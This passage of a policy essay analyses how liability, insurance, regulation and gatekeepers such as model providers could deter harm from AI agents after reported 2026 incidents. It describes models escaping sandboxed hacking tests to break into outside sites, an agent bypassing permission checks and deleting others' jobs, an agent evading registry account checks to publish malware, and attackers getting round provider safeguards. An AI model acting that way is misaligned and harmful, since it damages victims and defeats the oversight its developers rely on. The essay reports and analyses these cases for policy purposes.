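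A negligence rule also requires the court to know how much care is enough. Courts often look at what others in the industry do, and AISI says that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice in tests like its own. If a court accepted isolation alone as enough care, the laboratory in the example would take no other precautions. Strict liability avoids this problem because the laboratory, which knows most about its own tests, works out which precautions are worth buying. The argument against strict liability is that it also discourages useful work, because the laboratory would pay for all the accidents in safety tests that benefit everyone.

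Neither rule works if victims don't know whom to sue. The two companies Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed that a Claude model had broken in. Philadelphia's police learned about the false tip when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes outside researchers finding traces of agents, apparently OpenAI's, on a chemistry wiki, text-sharing sites and other pages.

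If victims trace only one escape in three, a laboratory that uses isolation alone expects to pay $100,000 in damages instead of $300,000, which brings its total cost, including the isolation, to $200,000. Adding monitoring would raise that total to at least $250,000 under either liability rule, so the laboratory skips it. Isolation is worth buying if the laboratory expects to pay for at least 14 per cent of the harm it causes, but monitoring is worth buying only if that share is at least 75 per cent under strict liability or 50 per cent under negligence. Liability can therefore lead laboratories to take cheap precautions even when enforcement is poor, but they will take expensive ones only if most incidents are traced.

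### When the firm can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. A court can take no more than they own, so they treat a $10 million accident as if it cost only that amount. The same laboratory test shows what a firm would do at different levels of wealth, assuming that victims trace every escape and that spending on precautions doesn't reduce what the firm can pay.

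| What the firm can pay | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Isolation and monitoring | Isolation and monitoring |
| $6 million | Isolation only | Isolation and monitoring |
| $2 million | Isolation only | Isolation only |
| $1 million | None | None |

A negligence rule does better in the second row because a careful firm owes no damages. Under that rule, monitoring costs a firm with $6 million an extra $150,000 but saves it an expected $180,000 in damages. Under strict liability, the firm would still owe damages for the remaining accidents, so monitoring would save it only $120,000, which is less than it costs.

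The companies behind the 2026 incidents are far from the bottom rows, but a small business or hobbyist who runs an agent with broad permissions may already be there. A break-in by an agent can cost a few dollars and do far more damage than the person running it could pay for with everything they own, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make such a person careful.

One response is to require anyone who runs dangerous tests or powerful agents to have a minimum amount of money. In the example, strict liability makes monitoring worthwhile once an operator has $7.5 million. But the rule would shut out small operators that would have been careful anyway, including university researchers and security start-ups.

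Another reply is compulsory insurance. If the insurer inspects the precautions and charges the expected harm, cover for the test costs $1 million a year with no precautions, $300,000 with isolation and $100,000 with both isolation and monitoring. The firm then chooses both, even if it owns very little. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them the same premium, and a firm that has paid it gains nothing by isolating its tests. Shavell compared the two replies in a 2005 paper and found that insurance keeps more useful activity going, provided insurers can observe care.

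Insurers have difficulty pricing AI risk for now, because they set prices from records of past accidents, and Anthropic's own testing before release did not predict its models' behaviour. They could still check simple things, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet.

### How organisations respond to sanctions

The argument so far assumes that companies respond to costs roughly as Becker described. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues reviewed the evidence on laws, punishments, inspections and other actions by regulators in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). Single measures mostly had weak or inconsistent effects. The clearest evidence was for combinations, such as inspections backed by penalties, which reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Many of the studies had weak designs, and they covered areas such as pollution and workplace safety, not computer security.

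One of the strongest individual results comes from a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward. It found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, which influenced mills that had not been fined. Penalties without a fine had no detectable effect. The study is encouraging for general deterrence, but those regulators could measure what the mills discharged, whereas nobody regularly samples what agents do on other people's computers.

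AI companies can change quickly, as they did in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and told staff to stop suspicious activity within 30 minutes unless they could show it was a false alarm. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all its hacking tests the day it found suspicious ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Anthropic paused some training too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

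No court or regulator had punished either company when it made these changes. The companies may have feared lawsuits, new laws or embarrassment, or been alarmed by what their models had done. It is impossible to say how much each motive contributed, or whether the changes will last once public attention moves on.

### The law in December 2026

Several recent rules affect companies whose agents cause harm without orders. Each leaves a gap for incidents like those of July.

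| Rule | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously | The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including carelessness where the claim requires it |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophe |
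| EU Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault | Only people can claim, so a company whose servers an agent broke into can't |
| US executive order on AI-enabled crime | Directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for illegal access to computers or other crimes | In an undirected attack, nobody used the AI to commit a crime |

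Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. California's AB 316 removes an excuse for doing this, as well as a legal defence. A business owner who tells an AI agent to raise revenue, and doesn't ask how, can no longer argue in court that the agent acted on its own. The owner can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

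SB 53 addresses incidents that nobody hears about, but it would probably have missed most of those in 2026. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That might describe the agents that got out of OpenAI's test, but a company's lawyers could easily argue otherwise.

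The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in claims and lost business, and outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, hiding it would cost an average of $2.2 million, including the fine. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make disclosure cheaper. This calculation ignores the reputational damage from an exposed cover-up, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that the law may not have required them to report. But it suggests that a state relying on the fine alone would receive reports mainly from companies that were willing to report anyway.

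Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the technology makes this too difficult for the victim to prove. The directive covers damage to private property and data but not to property used only for work. It is also doubtful whether a model that a company keeps for its own tests counts as a product on the market. If an AI assistant on sale destroyed a consumer's files, the consumer would have a much better claim than Hugging Face would.

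The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, may reach further. It is inquiring into Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can demand documents and testimony from companies under investigation. A company can break consumer protection law without intending to, for example by making misleading claims about its safeguards. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can impose an order and seek heavy penalties if the company breaches it. An inquiry also takes money and management time long before any finding, which punishes even a company that has done nothing wrong.

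Congress may still change these rules. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI laboratories were asking for. An exemption would remove most of the financial reason for care described in the table of precautions.

### Why carelessness is easier to deter than crime

A careless laboratory gains much less from an undirected attack than a criminal gains from a directed one. OpenAI had no use for Hugging Face's data and gained only the money and time it saved by not running its monitors on those tests. In the inequality, a threat has to outweigh the proceeds of the attack, q·v, to deter a criminal, but only the cost of the missing precaution to deter a laboratory. In the example, that cost is $100,000 for isolation and another $150,000 for monitoring.

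Laboratories are also easier to find than thieves and have more to lose. They have offices, bank accounts, customers and staff who may object to careless work. A thief can hide behind stolen keys and foreign servers, but a company that wants to sell its models can't hide for long. Longer prison sentences would do little to make a laboratory's managers more careful, because they don't expect to commit a crime, though they do expect bills, inspections and delays.

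However, competition makes precautions more expensive. OpenAI says its pause was costly and delayed its research. A company that stops training for a month while its rivals carry on may lose more than the precautions cost, and no plausible damages award for a break-in would be large enough to outweigh that loss. A rule that applies to every laboratory removes this disadvantage among those it covers.

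Liability should be enough to make established laboratories take basic precautions, such as checking that a test meant to be sealed actually is. It is less likely to make them monitor constantly or test more slowly unless regulators inspect their work or incidents reliably come to light. It has the least effect on small operators with few assets, and criminals have no reason to take precautions to protect their victims.

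## How much of the work can model providers and platforms do?

A criminal operator may have no assets to lose in a lawsuit and live where the police can't reach, but still needs a model, a server and a way to get paid. The companies that supply these can be fined. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when the law should impose duties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers, which he called gatekeeper liability. He was mainly thinking of lawyers and accountants, whose clients can't easily commit some frauds without them.

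The threat of punishment then falls on the gatekeeper, who can be found and has a business to protect, so it can work even if the offender fears nothing. A refusal lowers q, the chance of success, or raises a, the burden of finding help elsewhere, in the inequality.

### When gatekeeping works

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for this kind of liability:

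- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the offenders.
- Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can stop it reliably, even if offenders look for help elsewhere.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper. The first condition holds for operators whom the police can't reach. Whether the other three hold depends on the company.

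| Gatekeeper | Own reasons to act | Can offenders go elsewhere? | Can it detect misuse cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Bad publicity, though attackers can be paying customers | Yes, to open-weight models or stolen keys | Partly, because it receives the instructions, but defenders send similar ones |
| Cloud host | Complaints from victims | Yes, to hosts in other countries | Rarely, because it rents out computers without checking each task |
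| Software registry | Users' trust | Not easily, because victims download from the main registries | Sometimes, by checking who opens an account |
| Payment firm | Refunds and card-network rules | Not easily for card sales, but yes for ransoms in cryptocurrency | Yes, where investigators make test purchases |

Payment firms met the conditions well enough to hurt the sellers of pirated software. Registries also meet them fairly well, as one of the undirected attacks of 2026 shows. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it looked for money to buy a phone number for an email account and failed. Although a phone number costs little, needing one held up the agent until it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

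Cloud hosts are in a weaker position. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched Android apps for passwords used servers rented from Amazon, and downloading apps in bulk looks much the same whether a thief or a security researcher does it.

### Who should prevent what

Lemieux and Abouzeid divide the work of prevention by asking who controlled the agent, the target or the setting in the incidents of 2026.

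| Who | What they control | A failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training rewards, monitoring, rules for stopping a run | In the training runs behind two OpenAI cases, monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples |
| Evaluation partner | Isolation of the test and its written limits | None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model could attack |
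| Operator | Instructions, permissions, supervision | An Anthropic employee's old instructions bypassed permission checks, and an agent deleted other people's jobs |
| Platform | Account checks and outside connections | GitHub let an agent open accounts for invented people |
| The agent | Nothing | |

They give developers the main duty in most kinds of incident, because developers are best placed to restrain the agent. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to best practices, which passes part of the duty to those organisations.

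Deciding who should have a duty to prevent future harm is different from deciding who is to blame for past harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that being able to prevent harm is a reason to consider giving someone a duty, but doesn't prove that they have a legal one or that they are at fault. The Australian health agency could have protected its test server as well as its main site, which would have been one of the cheapest ways to stop the agent, but that doesn't mean the agency was to blame for being probed.

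The agent gets neither the duty nor the blame because it doesn't control the conditions that led to its conduct, including its training, permissions and task. Developers can train an agent to stop when a task is impossible, but Lemieux and Abouzeid count that as the developer's duty. This division is sensible because it assigns the work to people who can be held to it, and it would still be sensible if agents turned out to respond to threats.

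The scheme covers only undirected attacks, because Lemieux and Abouzeid left out cases where a person ordered the harm. In a directed attack, the operator is the offender and won't supervise the agent to protect the victim. Providers and platforms then have to do more, with less information about what the operator wants.

### What providers do

Kraakman described three roles for gatekeepers, and model providers now play all of them. A bouncer turns away people who look like trouble, as a provider does when it bans an account. A chaperone stays with the client and watches what they do, as monitoring software does during a conversation. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities.

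Chaperoning is the hardest because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A company that scans its own code for weaknesses makes much the same request as a thief who stole it. Anthropic therefore trains its classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers, to sort hacking-related requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, doesn't answer requests that its classifiers flag. A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also released Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, under the name Mythos. Separate versions let a provider check who customers are before giving them the more dangerous abilities.

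Attackers want those abilities. The Russian-speaking group that switched to an AI company's stolen keys was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen ways to get access, including attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, and that all of them failed.

Providers can also see an operation earlier than others do. A social media company sees propaganda once somebody posts it, but a provider may see the operators planning the campaign and writing the posts. Anthropic passes findings to authorities, other companies and victims. It also receives tips, and it found one Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after outside investigators alerted it.

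### Do bans and safeguards reduce attacks?

Anthropic found no hacking by malicious users on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the attackers used its less capable models. This fits the view that strong safeguards keep attackers away, but Fable had been public for less than three months. The attackers may also have been content with the older models, which were good enough to break into dozens of organisations.

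There is less evidence on bans. The share of riskier accounts among the 832 that Anthropic analysed rose over the year, so bans did not stop the more dangerous use from growing, though it might have grown faster without them. To find out, a provider would have to track what attackers did after losing their accounts. The published figures count only accounts, so they don't show how many attackers gave up.

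Some banned attackers come straight back. Anthropic found people behind propaganda campaigns using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that hid their location. Others use stolen API keys, which criminal resellers buy in bulk and replace as they run out. One group of resellers advertised cheap Claude access, but secretly supplied a different model and stole the buyers' passwords.

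The sooner a provider bans an attacker's account, the more the ban achieves. Suppose an attacker needs one day to get a new account. If the provider takes ten days to notice and ban each account, the attacker can work 91 per cent of the time. If it takes an hour, the attacker can work 4 per cent of the time. Blocking requests as they arrive should therefore do more than careful investigations afterwards, at least against attackers who can replace an account easily. Providers still need investigations to warn victims and find the people responsible.

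### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works once an attacker has a copy of the model. Zittrain described a similar loss of control over file sharing twenty years ago. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but the ruling had no practical effect on how people spread and used such programs. Newer ones often had no central website or service that anyone could shut down.

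Open-weight models have been improving quickly. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier.

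K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only a few months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a way in that was put there deliberately, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks, which many of the victims of 2026 had.

A company that publishes a model's weights can limit attackers' use of the model only before publication. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

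| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. A model that learns to write and repair software well probably also learns much of what it needs for hacking, so removing the obvious material leaves much of that knowledge in place.

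Retrying may shrink the difference further. If failures were random, two attempts at each task would raise the released model's success rate to 96 per cent and the uncut model's to 99. Failures probably aren't entirely random, since some tasks may need the knowledge that Moonshot removed. Someone with the weights could also try to train that knowledge back in.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it succeeded on this test because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. Moonshot's removal of dangerous material therefore denies little to an attacker, who can download DeepSeek's model instead. Removal would do more if all the leading publishers did it, but one that refused could undo much of the effect.

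A model's large size gives defenders some help. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters and would need roughly 1.5 to 3 terabytes of memory to run, about 50 to 100 times what a good laptop has. Most attackers would therefore have to rent servers, and a cloud host could cut them off after a complaint. This helps less with smaller models, which keep getting better.

### Arguments about stronger duties

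The main argument for stronger duties is that safeguards keep capable agents from some attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 attackers use closed models and each breaks into ten targets a year. A new duty blocks 800 of them. Half of those give up and the other half switch to open-weight models that are half as effective, so break-ins fall from 10,000 to 4,000 a year.

If the open models become equally good, break-ins fall only to 6,000. If, as well as that, only 80 of the blocked attackers give up, break-ins fall only to 9,200, and the duty achieves very little. So the benefit depends mostly on how many people stop when the easiest tool refuses them. Warnings seemed to keep newcomers away from booter services, which suggests that some novices would stop. Experienced attackers are more likely to switch tools. Cisco Talos saw one move to a model without safeguards after repeated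 refusals.

Defenders bear the consequences when a classifier makes mistakes. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. In a million sessions, it catches 90 malicious sessions and flags about 10,000 innocent ones. The attackers Herley described had the same difficulty picking out the few people worth attacking.

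CyberScoop reported that Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. Anthropic expected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions to be switched to the weaker model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO, a security magazine, that routine work such as responding to break-ins went to the weaker model in early tests. A weaker answer is much less severe than a ban, so it makes sense as a response to requests that are only suspicious. But a defender who gets weaker help during a break-in may lose critical hours.

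Monitoring also intrudes on customers' privacy. If the provider's staff read every flagged session in the example, more than 99 per cent of what they read would come from innocent customers, including companies discussing weaknesses they haven't yet fixed. Automatic checks reduce this intrusion, but a person still needs to look at the session before a serious decision such as reporting someone to the police.

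A badly designed duty can also discourage providers from looking for misuse. In the 1990s, American courts treated the online service Prodigy more harshly than its rival CompuServe over defamatory posts, because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a similar danger for AI, because developers who can be sued have a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, which society depends heavily on them to find. Ramakrishnan still defends liability for carelessness, but wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

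Strict liability would make the problem worse. A provider that had to pay for every attack by a customer would probably refuse nearly all security work, since it earns little from each customer and could owe millions. Legal scholars have raised this objection to strict liability for online services generally, and *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) argues that a version designed for financial markets is also unsuitable for gatekeepers such as AI auditors. A duty to take specific steps, such as monitoring the riskiest requests and acting on reports of stolen keys within hours, would be easier to meet and wouldn't penalise a provider for what it finds.

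Stronger controls may also give investigators less evidence, because an attacker who switches to a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no provider records and is harder to warn, identify or arrest.
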